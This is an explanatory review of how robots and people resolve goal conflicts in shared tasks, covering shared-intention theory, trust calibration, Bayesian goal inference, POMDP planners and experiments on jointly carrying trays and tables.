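# How robots and people settle conflicting goals when they work together

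## What teamwork asks of a robot with goals of its own

Human-robot teamwork is work that people and robots do together, on a shared task or just in a shared space. Research on it draws on robotics, psychology and the philosophy of action, and for a long time it treated the robot as a clever tool that an operator commands. Users have little to disagree with in such a tool, but they have more in a robot that carries out tasks by itself. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) begins with an example in which a household service robot comes into the kitchen while someone is preparing a meal and asks the cook to step aside so that it can clean the floor. The cook needs to stand at the stove and the robot has to clean that same spot, so one of them will have to wait.

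This is a goal conflict, a situation in which the person's goal and the robot's goal cannot both be fully met. It is easy to confuse with a misunderstanding or a malfunction. If the robot wrongly expects the cook to leave the room, that is a misunderstanding, and the cook can clear it up in one sentence. A robot that keeps running into the cook because a sensor has failed is malfunctioning and needs repair. A rough test for a goal conflict is whether the two would still disagree if both knew all the facts and all the hardware worked.

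The test is useful because these cases look much the same from outside. *COMMET* (2025), which describes a system for household robots that move about and handle objects, lists four kinds of "conflict" that people cause such a robot: the object it came for is gone, another person gives it a command or tries to interact with it, somebody occupies the space or the object it needs, or something has changed state (a door is now closed, a container is full). A second person's command or a cook standing in the robot's way may well set a person's goal against the robot's, but a closed door does not. Even when goals do conflict, the conflict can disappear, since a person the robot sees blocking its path from across the room may have moved by the time it arrives.

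### Where a robot's goals come from

A robot has a goal in the sense that its control program selects actions because they lead to some outcome, even though the robot has no stake in that outcome. Someone may specify the outcome by assigning a task, or an owner may set standing priorities, such as putting cleaning before quiet. Engineers may also write a reward function, a formula that gives every outcome a score, and leave the program to find the behaviour that scores highest.

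The kind of conflict the cook faces depends on who gave the robot its goal. Babel and colleagues ask whether the cook's answer would depend on who gave the command to clean, and it plausibly should. If the cook gave it an hour ago, it conflicts with what the cook wants now, and the cook can presumably cancel it. If a flatmate gave it, the conflict is between the cook and the flatmate, who is out of the house. In public places, the people in the robot's way usually had no part in its task. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between the robot's task and the wishes of the people it meets.

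The form of a goal also affects whether the robot acts and when it stops. *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2004) describes a control program for a humanoid robot that distinguishes "state-change" goals from "just-do-it" goals. For a state-change goal, the program first checks whether the action is needed, then repeats it until the world is in the desired state. For a just-do-it goal, it performs the action once, whatever the state of the world. In the kitchen, a robot with the state-change goal "the floor is clean" would leave if somebody had already mopped, but otherwise it would keep coming back to the stove. With the just-do-it goal "mop the floor", it would mop once, even if the floor was already spotless. An owner who says "clean the kitchen" has probably not thought about which kind of goal they are giving the robot.

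### Acting together

Philosophers were asking what distinguishes acting together from merely acting at the same time well before roboticists needed an answer. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives conditions that together suffice for a shared intention, and illustrates them with two people who travel to Boston. Each intends that the two of them make the trip, and that they make it partly because of the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their sub-plans, such as those about tickets and luggage, fit together, and that they respond to one another along the way. Each keeps the intention, other things equal, only as long as the other does. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

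Sub-plans can differ and still mesh, as long as the partners can carry them all out. In an older example from Bratman, two people set out to paint a house. If one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, their sub-plans clash. If one wants cheap paint and the other wants paint from a particular shop, their sub-plans mesh, because they can buy cheap paint from that shop.

Bratman's account of shared intention is useful for goal conflict because its condition on meshing sub-plans concerns what the partners intend. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman does not explicitly require that the sub-plans actually mesh. Two painters who disagree about the colour can therefore still share an intention to paint the house, provided both intend to settle the disagreement. Bratman also says that one function of a shared intention is to provide a framework for bargaining,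 and he allows that the partners may have quite different reasons for taking part. But a robot whose program cannot alter its sub-plans at all cannot do its part in settling disagreements.

In *On Acting Together* (1990), Levesque, Cohen and Nunes wanted a definition of acting together precise enough for formal logic. In their example, driver A leads driver B in a convoy until B knows the way home. If each merely intends to do his own part as long as the other does, A could speed away when he realises that he has no idea where B lives, and B could pull over to enjoy the scenery when he recognises his street. The arrangement can fail even if both drivers are considerate, because B may pull over with engine trouble and A may conclude that B now knows the way.

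Their remedy is a commitment that leaves a duty behind when one partner privately discovers that the goal is met or out of reach. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal when three things hold:

- They mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved.
- They mutually believe that each of them has it as a goal.
- Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for it has lapsed, they go on mutually believing that each has it at least as a "weak goal". An agent with a weak goal either still wants the outcome, or has privately found that it is achieved or impossible and now has the goal of making that known to the other.

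Once B privately recognises his street, he no longer has the goal, so the joint commitment is over. The weak goal remains, so B has to signal before he turns off. The duty to communicate therefore follows from the definition and doesn't need to be added separately.

This theory barely covers conflicting priorities. Levesque and colleagues note in a footnote that a better version would let an agent drop a goal when it conflicts with one of higher priority. In another footnote, they suggest that the escape clause about lapsed reasons could cover an unresolvable disagreement. That gives partners who disagree a proper way to leave, but the theory doesn't include a way for them to stay and settle the disagreement.

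Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab built robots on these ideas. They took the commitment to mutual support from Bratman, and the duty to communicate from the joint-intention theory that Cohen and Levesque had developed further in *Teamwork* (1991). *Working Collaboratively with Humanoid Robots*, by Breazeal, Brooks and colleagues, describes Leonardo, a humanoid about two and a half feet tall that faces a person across a row of buttons. Together they work through a task such as switching every button on and then off again. The task is a tree of steps, each with its own goal. At each step, the program checks whether the goal is already met and whether the robot can do the step. The robot then takes a turn, leaves the turn to the person, or asks for help.

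In this arrangement, the person requests the task and both parties then work from the same task tree, so their overall goals never differ. Breazeal and colleagues do worry about a robot that hoards the tools, or assembles parts in an order that makes its partner's work harder. But those are conflicts between sub-plans under a common goal, whereas the cook never took on the goal of cleaning the floor.

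### Ten challenges, and why a planner is not enough

In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues, who study how people work with automated systems, set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They start from joint activity, in which two or more parties coordinate their actions, and argue that it has four basic requirements.

The parties need what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together. It commits them to align their goals to some degree, which typically means that someone relaxes a short-term goal of their own so that the team can reach a longer-term one. The long-term goal need not be shared. Drivers on a highway each want to get home safely themselves, yet they keep to a compact about the rules of the road. Members may also leave the compact, but leaving without a signal breaks the team. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example,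 may have good reason to break the rules, and can switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the usual predictions no longer apply.

The other requirements are that the parties can predict one another, can redirect one another when conditions or priorities change, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. These requirements can conflict. Klein and colleagues note that a machine that adapts to its operator's style may become harder to predict, which may make the operator hesitate to adapt in turn.

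Challenges five to seven bear most directly on conflict. The fifth is that a machine must make its status and intentions obvious to its teammates. As evidence, Klein and colleagues cite airline pilots, whom highly automated flight management systems have left wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The sixth is that the machine must read its partners' signals, including slight ones such as a pause or a quickening pace. The seventh is goal negotiation, which is any exchange, by words, movement or force, through which partners change or rank their goals until they can act together. A machine can negotiate only if it can convey its current goals and the goals it might adopt instead.

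Klein and colleagues think that traditional planning software fails at this because of how it is designed. Such a planner takes in a set of goals and returns a plan, as if that plan could handle every situation. In the kitchen, the planner receives "floor clean by six" and computes a route. It treats the cook as an obstacle, and if the cook does not move, it looks for another route or reports failure. Moving the deadline to seven, or skipping the square metre in front of the stove, would solve the problem, but both would change the goal, which the planner takes as a fixed input. Klein and colleagues want planning to be incremental and open to revision while the work goes on. They argue that a machine that cannot represent, reason about or modify its own goals will get in the way of the team.

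Klein and colleagues based this argument on analysis and on accidents in other fields, and ran no experiment to test it. They also doubted that any automation that existed then, or was expected soon, could enter fully into the kind of compact people make with each other. Machines have since become far better at conversation, but that may not have solved the problem. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put current vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, in charge of a simulated household robot. The models went through 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks, in which residents talk to the robot and react to what it does. Every frontier model succeeded least often in the set of episodes about dealing with several people at once, and competing requests caused the most trouble. The models were generally good at remembering what residents had told them, but weaker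 at working out what a resident believed.

This is some evidence that a robot can speak fluently without being able to meet the seventh challenge. The evidence is indirect, because the competing interests in the episodes belong mainly to the residents, which makes the robot more a referee than a party to the conflict. Kim and colleagues also designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which makes scoring possible but removes much of what people negotiate about.

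Some of the same researchers later turned these ideas into a design method called coactive design (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*). They want designers to ask how the parties depend on each other instead of how autonomous a machine should be. The dependence is hard if one party cannot proceed without the other, and soft if the other's help, such as a progress report or a warning, is useful but not essential. They suspect that support for soft dependence separates great teams from good ones.

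### Trust, and why reliability is not enough of it

Someone who works beside a robot with goals of its own has to decide how much to leave to it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the machine's advice or leaving a task to it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

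Trust can be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. They say trust should also be specific, so that a person can trust one function but not another, or trust the machine today but not tomorrow.

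Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why somebody built it and whether people are using it as the designer intended. In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, the extent to which the other person's motives match one's own. Lee and See report that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. They cite research on close relationships between people for this, so applying it to machines is a reasonable guess.

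The kitchen robot is doing exactly what its designers built it to do, in the place they meant it for, and it is still in the way, so their intent is not much help in judging how far to trust it. Calibration should be defined more strictly here, as trust that matches what the robot will do for this person, which depends on its goals as well as its skill.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A robot repeatedly chooses between two options on a person's behalf, and the person cannot tell which one is better for her. By its own aims, the robot picks the better option 95% of the time. In 70% of cases its aims favour the option that also serves the person, and in the other 30% they favour the other one. Assume that it errs equally often in both kinds of case. It then serves her when the aims agree and it chooses correctly, and also when the aims differ and it slips:

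0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

A robot with a true reliability of 95% serves a person 68% of the time if its aims match hers in 70% of cases. If she bases her trust on the reliability figure, she overtrusts the robot by 27 percentage points. Higher reliability would hardly help, since even a robot that never erred would serve her only 70% of the time. Raising the match between their aims to 80%, at the same reliability, would increase that to 77%. If their aims matched in fewer than half of cases, a more reliable robot would serve her less often.

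Now suppose she learns in which cases the aims differ. If there are only two options, she can follow the robot when the aims agree and do the opposite when they differ. She is then right 95% of the time, even though the robot has not changed. Real choices rarely have only two options, but the example helps show why Chiou and Lee claim that resolving conflicting goals may matter more than reliability.

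### Putting goals into numbers

Engineers who want a robot to handle such differences need to write them down, usually as reward weights, which are numbers that set how much each of several objectives counts for an agent. The kitchen robot might rate every plan from 0 to 1 on how soon the floor gets clean and on how little the plan disturbs the cook. Mopping now rates 0.9 and 0.2, and waiting until after dinner rates 0.3 and 1.0. With a weight of 0.7 on the floor and 0.3 on not disturbing the cook, mopping now scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and waiting scores 0.51, so the robot mops. If the two weights are swapped but the ratings stay the same, the scores become 0.41 and 0.79, and the robot waits. Value alignment, in the narrow sense that applies to robots like this one, is the match between the robot's reward weights and the person's.

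The robot's weights are in its program, but it has to infer the person's weights from what the person says and does. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each candidate goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Take a person crossing a warehouse who may care most about being safe or most about being fast. The short aisle is full of forklifts and the long one is empty. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal. It assumes that a person who wants to be safe takes the detour with probability 0.8, and a person who wants to be fast takes it with probability 0.2. The person takes the detour. The probability of "safe" is now

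(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After a second detour on another trip it is about 0.94, and after a third about 0.98.

A robot can use such beliefs to choose actions with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for decisions in which something that matters, here the person's goal, can't be observed directly. The model specifies the possible states of the world (including the hidden parts), how actions change them, what the robot observes, and the reward for each outcome. The robot keeps a probability for every hidden state, updates it by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward.

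One advantage of the model is that the robot can use it to decide when to ask about the person's goal. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for help that fits the goal, loses 10 for help that does not, and loses 1 for asking a question, which the person always answers truthfully. After one detour, acting on the best guess earns an expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, while asking first earns 9. After three detours, the guess earns an expected 9.7 or so, and the robot does better to act without asking.

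All of this depends on the assumed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and on the person's behaviour being informative, which it often is not. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) stresses that many goals share their first actions. If a pallet blocks the short aisle, everybody takes the detour, and the probability of "safe" stays at 0.5 however long the robot watches. The paper proposes that the robot plan its own movements to bring the person to a point where the candidate goals call for different next actions. That should speed up the inference, but it also means that the robot is steering people in order to learn about them.

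Correctly inferring a person's goal resolves only part of a conflict. In the kitchen, the robot can easily tell the cook's goal from the pan on the stove, but it has no way to decide with the cook which of them should wait.

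## Carrying a table together

Unlike a cook and a robot who want the same patch of floor, two partners carrying a table can't take turns, because the table can only go one way at a time. If they disagree, they feel it in their hands almost at once. This makes shared carrying a good way to study how partners negotiate goals without words, and force sensors in the handles can record most of the negotiation.

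Engineers have often avoided the problem by giving the robot a fixed role. According to *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), in a large body of work the robot estimates where the person wants to go and follows. This robot has no destination of its own, so the two have nothing to negotiate.

### Soft goals and hard goals

*Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (Rysbek, Oh and colleagues, 2023) classifies shared carrying by where each partner wants to go and how firmly. A partner with no goal follows. A partner with a soft goal prefers one destination but will give it up if the other resists. A partner with a hard goal has to reach a particular destination and must bring the other along. If the partners have agreed on a destination beforehand, they don't need to negotiate direction. If they haven't, conflict arises only when both have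 a goal and the goals differ.

When one partner has a hard goal and the other has a soft one, the partner with the soft goal should give way after noticing how firmly the other pulls. The conflict is short, and the only possible outcome is the one the hard goal requires.

If both partners have hard goals, no outcome is acceptable to both, because they are holding a single tray and each must reach a different place without giving up. Either partner can pull harder to show truthfully how committed it is, but the other is not free to yield. A partner with a hard goal is like the planner that Klein and colleagues criticised, which takes its goal as a fixed input. Rysbek and colleagues set this pairing aside as unresolvable.

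When both partners have soft goals, they have to negotiate, because either could yield and neither knows where the other wants to go or how much the other cares. They can find out only by pulling a little and noticing how the other responds. Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact calls for partners to relax some of their own goals, which in effect means holding soft goals.

### Reading a conflict from force

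Suppose one partner pulls a tray to the right with a force of 10 newtons and the other pulls left with 8. Most of the force cancels out, leaving 2 newtons to move the tray. The difference between the two forces, with left counted as negative, is 18 newtons, and this stretches the tray. If both partners pull right instead, 18 newtons move the tray and the difference drops to 2. *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation* (2023), from the same group, describes a sharp rise in this difference when partners head for different destinations.

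Force readings alone are hard to interpret while people walk, because every footstep and change of grip also shows up in them. Rysbek and colleagues therefore multiply each partner's force by the velocity of that partner's handle, which gives the partner's power. If the tray in the example drifts right at half a metre per second, the partner pulling right contributes 5 watts and the partner pulling left contributes minus 4. Negative power means that a partner is resisting the motion. The researchers calculate the force, velocity and power along the line to each possible destination to work out where that partner would rather go.

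The data came from 16 people, who formed 24 pairs over four days. Each pair carried a 2.3-kilogram tray to one of three spots, about 2.4 metres away and 40 degrees apart. Each person was privately given either no goal or a soft or hard goal with a destination, and partners were not allowed to talk, gesture or make eye contact. The researchers timed each negotiation from the starting beep until the tray was on a steady course for one of the spots.

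Pairs who knew their common destination in advance settled fastest. Among the others, pairs with a hard goal and no conflict were quick. Pairs with conflicting soft goals took significantly longer, but so did pairs in which a follower worked with a soft-goal partner, even though they had nothing to disagree about. A robot that took hesitation as a sign of conflict would often be wrong, since hesitation may only mean that nobody is leading.

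The force records also show how people take turns. Rysbek and colleagues suggest that partners pull and then pause for a response because reactions take time. Some participants with soft goals gave up almost immediately, while others pulled much harder than their instructions called for. The sample is small, and each person appears in three pairs, so the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

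### A robot arm that pulls back

The group then built these roles into a robot. *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (Rysbek, Li and colleagues) describes an industrial arm that holds one end of a similar tray. A classifier matches the current force, velocity and position readings to one of three destinations. The group trained it on 12 short trials from two people, and it was right about 93% of the time on six further trials.

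What the arm does next depends on its assigned role:

- With no goal, it waits until the classifier has gathered enough evidence for one destination, then helps to carry the tray there.
- With a hard goal, it pushes towards its own destination. While the classifier detects that the person is heading elsewhere, the program increases the push, up to a safe maximum. When the person comes round, it eases off. If the stretch on the tray exceeds a safety limit, the arm slows down and stops.
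- With a soft goal, it behaves in the same way until the stretch passes a lower limit. Then it adopts the destination that the person seems to want. If the disagreement still continues, the program assumes that it has misread the person and goes back to following.

The arm detects conflict from the classifier's output and estimates how serious it is from the stretch. People in the earlier study also got stuck sometimes, but they recovered by talking or gesturing and starting again, whereas the arm can only stop.

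Ten people each completed 24 trials with the arm, and neither side knew the other's goal. With a hard goal, the arm brought the tray to its own destination in 78 of 90 trials. It stopped for safety in 8 and failed to reach its destination in the other 4. With a soft goal, it behaved as intended in 117 of 130 trials. In the 60 trials in which both sides had soft goals, the tray went to the arm's destination 34 times and to the person's 26 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the arm 6.2 out of 7 for responsiveness and 5.4 for predictability, but they had no other robot to compare it with.

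The 78 out of 90 is presumably not a rate of conflicts won, because goals were drawn at random and in some trials the person would have had no goal or the same goal as the arm. If I were holding the other end of the tray, I would worry more that the arm gives up a soft goal when someone pulls hard enough, because pulling hard is only loosely connected with having a good reason.

A strong person with a mild preference will get their way more often than a frail person with a sore back. The arm also starts every trial with no estimate of how willing the person is to go along.

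### When to insist and when to give in

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, base the robot's plan on that estimate. In their example, a person and HERB, a mobile robot that can handle objects, have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces either towards the door or away from it. HERB's forward-pointing sensor can detect the door only when HERB faces it, so the program rates that position higher. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer the other position. If the person and HERB try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

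To plan for this, the robot needs a model of how people respond to disagreement. The bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person and the robot are each always in some mode, a settled way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise. The person remembers only the last few rounds, three in the main experiments, and takes each partner's mode to be the one they followed most often in those rounds. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with a probability called adaptability, written α, and otherwise keeps their own. α ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches as soon as they notice the disagreement. The model also allows a small probability of moves that fit neither mode.

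The robot can observe the table and the recent moves but not α, so its planner is a POMDP in which α is the only hidden variable, with possible values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The planner gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

### Two refusals, worked through

Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for each value of α. In round 1, the robot and the person turn in opposite directions. The robot learns nothing about α from this, because the person had not yet seen which way the robot would turn.

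In round 2, the person has seen the robot's way and still refuses it. A person with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α, so by Bayes' rule the robot multiplies its probabilities for the five values of α by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, then rescales them to sum to 1. If the person refuses again in round 3, the robot repeats the calculation. The average of α, weighted by these probabilities, is the chance that the person will switch in the next round.

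The robot also needs rewards to decide what to do. In this invented example, its own way is worth 10, the person's way is worth 7, and each round of delay reduces the reward by a tenth. I also assume that giving in ends the disagreement at once, for a reward of 7. If the robot persists for one more round and gives in only after another refusal, it gets 10 if the person switches and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 if not. Before any refusal, the expected reward for this plan is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.3 = 8.15.

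| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Chance of switching | Persist once more | Give in now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 8.15 | 7 |
| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 7.23 | 7 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 | 6.92 | 7 |

The robot persists in rounds 2 and 3, then yields in round 4. If the person had switched in round 3, the table would have turned the robot's way. How long the robot holds out depends on the stakes. If the person's way were worth 9 instead of 7, the robot would yield after one refusal.

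The program could mistake a refusal for adaptation if its memory was too short. In a pilot with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the memory to one round. In 23% of cases, the robot gave in just as the person switched, so they swapped modes and still disagreed. The person would then go back to the original mode. A program with a one-round memory compares this move with the robot's last one and, because they match, counts the person as having adapted. With a three-round memory, it can detect that the person has returned to their original mode, and it counts the move as a refusal.

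### Against robots that never adapt or always learn the preference

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. To make the worse way attractive, they told participants that the table was already turned slightly towards it. They left out anyone who preferred the robot's way from the start. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a fixed robot that always turned the table its own way, and a third with a robot that learned the person's preference through cross-training, in which the two swap roles for a while.

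Everyone with the fixed robot ended up doing the task the robot's way, since they could not finish it otherwise. With the adaptive robot 57% did, and with the cross-trained robot 26%. The fixed robot is far better if all that counts is how often the table ends up the better way round.

The argument for the adaptive robot therefore rests on trust. Participants who worked with it agreed more strongly that their robot was trustworthy than those who worked with the fixed robot did (p = 0.048), but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. The trust result is weak because this comparison tested three questions, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. Trust in the adaptive robot was also no worse than trust in the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale, and this result remained significant after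 correction. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, quotes a participant who called the fixed robot "stubborn". More accommodating participants made excuses for the robot and guessed that it could not move backwards.

The researchers also expected people to trust a robot more if it gave in, and to be more willing to follow it later if they trusted it more. They had 43 people do the task in two parts and reset the robot's estimate of α in between. Trust rose among those who had refused to adapt in the first part, but only 13% of them switched in the second. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, and they had just seen their way work.

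In a further experiment, 58 people turned the table with the robot and then passed it in a hallway, where both wanted the same side. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. One said "I stood my ground", explaining that the robot "would eventually figure it out". Those who had adapted to the robot when turning the table split evenly between adapting again and insisting on their own way.

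This fits poorly with a model that treats adaptability as a fixed property of a person. Willingness to switch seems to depend partly on what people expect the robot to do, and if it reliably gives in after two refusals, people learn to refuse twice. Nikolaidis and colleagues similarly suggest, but did not test, that people adapt less when they believe the robot is more adaptable.

### What if the person is right?

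In all of these experiments, the researchers assumed that the robot's way is better. They gave the planner the possible modes and the value of each outcome as inputs. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) make a related assumption in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where a person and a robot clear a table. They assume that both share one measure of performance, so trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems.

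The table-turning task barely qualifies as a goal conflict under the rough test of whether the two would still disagree if both knew all the facts. Both want the table out of the room, and a person who knew about the sensor would have little reason to object. The robot is guiding someone who lacks a piece of information, and explaining it in one sentence might work better than three rounds of tugging. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extends the approach to a robot that can speak.

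*Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* objects that the robot may not be the better guide. Suppose the person has a weak wrist, or has noticed a toddler behind the robot, so the robot's way is really worth 4 instead of 10. The robot can't learn this from a refusal, because a refusal changes its estimate of α but not the rewards. The program therefore treats a refusal made for a good reason as stubbornness.

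With the numbers from the worked example, the robot gets its way by the end of round 3 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63%. It expects its plan to earn about 8.3, but the plan actually earns about 4.6, and giving in before round 2 would have earned 7. The harm falls mostly on people who trust the robot and go along with it, because they get the sore wrist, whereas someone who never gives in loses a couple of rounds.

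One partial remedy is for the robot to lead only when the person seems undecided. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to a person and a robot who choose among several destinations in a shared space. If none of the destinations explains the person's movements well, the program treats the person as undecided and picks the robot's destination to steer them towards an efficient division of the work. Otherwise it is meant to leave the person's choice alone. This protects people who act decisively, whether their reasons are good or bad.

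### Patience that runs out

Newer work on carrying assumes that the person has limited patience. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) consider a person and a robot who carry an object through gaps between obstacles. The robot scores each route by its length plus a penalty for narrow gaps. They assume the person does the same, but with a distorted sense of distance and risk, so the person and the robot may prefer different routes.

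The robot leads at first. The program keeps a running total of the person's discomfort. At every step, it adds the probability that the person would rather be heading for a different gap. The person's stubbornness is its starting value multiplied by e^(g/η), where g is the total so far and η is the person's tolerance. As stubbornness rises toward 1, the robot gives the person's preferences more weight in choosing the route. Once stubbornness exceeds 1, the robot follows for the rest of the trip. If stubbornness starts at 0.5 and discomfort grows by 0.6 per step (both figures invented), a person with a tolerance of 5 takes over after 6 steps, and one with a tolerance of 15 takes over after 18.

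Here, the robot's persistence makes the person more stubborn, whereas in the bounded-memory model a refusal shows how stubborn the person already was, and the robot loses only time by persisting.

Mahmud and colleagues estimated tolerance from 20 people, who watched videos of a robot leading and indicated when they would stop following it. They then simulated carrying the table. For people of medium or high tolerance, the average cost in one layout fell from about 2,280 with a robot that always followed to about 1,767 with their method. For the least tolerant, it fell only to about 2,214. In an example from that layout, the method does better because the simulated person takes over only after the pair have moved so far along the robot's route that the person now prefers it too.

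The study was a simulation in which nobody carried anything, a limitation Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge. In their hypothesis, the comparison is a robot that always leads, but in the simulation it is one that always follows. A robot that always led would presumably have done very well, because the simulation scores routes using the robot's own formula for length and risk. If a person avoids a gap for a reason outside that formula, such as a wet floor, the model treats this as misjudging the distance.

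## Telling what a partner wants from what a partner can do

The table-turning model treats a person who refuses to turn the table the robot's way as stubborn, even if they refuse because of a weak wrist. A robot can make the same mistake whenever a partner leaves something undone. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a household robot whose new partner leaves the bulky objects to it, or keeps avoiding part of the home. The person may be following a deliberate strategy, or may be unable to do that part of the work.

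If a person leaves a box where it is because she doesn't want it moved, the robot should leave it there too, but if she can't lift it, the robot should probably move it for her. She can have the same difficulty interpreting the robot. If it drives past the box because its arm is too weak, she may conclude that it has other priorities and distrust its aims for no good reason.

### What each partner can't see

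*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) treats the two uncertainties as one problem. A robot helps a person who cannot tell it directly what she wants, and neither knows at the start what the other can do. The researchers call their model the TICC-POMDP, where TICC stands for trust, intent and capability calibration. It has three hidden variables:

- The person's goal, written θ. In the shopping version, this is one of a known set of shopping lists.
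- The person's capability, written ψ, which gives her chance of success at each kind of action.
- The person's belief about the robot, written φ, which is what she thinks the robot can do.

The model includes the third because her choices depend on it. For example, she may leave an item on the shelf because she expects the robot to fetch it.

The two partners take turns. When the robot tries something, both see whether it worked, and the person revises her estimate of the robot's abilities. She then acts based on her goal and that estimate. The robot sees what she tried and how it turned out, and updates its probabilities for her goal, her abilities and her estimate of the robot's abilities. This stays manageable because the model assumes that her goal and abilities are fixed throughout the task, and that only her estimate changes as she watches the robot act.

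### A jar on the top shelf

An invented example shows how the two explanations compete. A person and a robot are shopping, and there is a jar on the top shelf. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her wanting the jar and 0.8 to her being able to reach it, and treats the two as independent. If she wants the jar and can reach it, she takes it nine times out of ten. In all other cases, she walks past.

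When she walks past the jar, the robot multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance that she would walk past in that case (0.1 if she wants the jar and can reach it, 1 in the other three cases), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The chance that she wants the jar falls from 0.50 to 0.22, and the chance that she can't reach it rises from 0.20 to 0.31. Seeing her walk past again would change these only slightly, to 0.17 and 0.33.

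A better move is to put the jar on a low counter in front of her, so that her reach no longer matters. Suppose she then takes it 90% of the time if she wants it and, out of politeness, 5% of the time if she doesn't.

| | Wants it, can reach | Wants it, can't reach | Doesn't want it, can reach | Doesn't want it, can't reach | Chance she wants it | Chance she can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
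| At the start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| She walks past | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Then she takes it from the counter | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Or she leaves it on the counter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

If she takes the jar, the robot learns about both what she wants and what she can reach, because someone who wanted the jar but walked past it probably couldn't reach it. If she leaves it, the robot's estimate of her reach returns almost to where it started, because walking past a jar she doesn't want is no evidence about her reach.

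A robot that assumes everyone can reach everything would misread her walking past the jar and put the chance that she wants it at only 0.09. Suppose a wanted jar in the basket earns 10 points, an unwanted one loses 10, and moving the jar to the counter takes away 1. The first robot, which doesn't make that assumption, expects to gain about 0.6 points by moving the jar, so it moves it. The second expects to lose about 0.6 and drives on, so she goes home without the jar even if she wanted it.

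Her opinion of the robot matters too. Suppose she thinks the robot is good at reaching top shelves, so she leaves the jar to it seven times out of ten even when she wants the jar and can reach it herself. Walking past the jar is then weak evidence that she doesn't want it, and the chance that she does falls only to 0.43.

### Acting to teach and to find out

Putting the jar on the counter does some of the shopping and also tests a guess about her reach. The TICC-POMDP doesn't need a separate rule for actions like this because, as in any POMDP, an action's value includes the later benefit of what the robot learns from it. Knowing about her reach would help with everything else on the top shelf.

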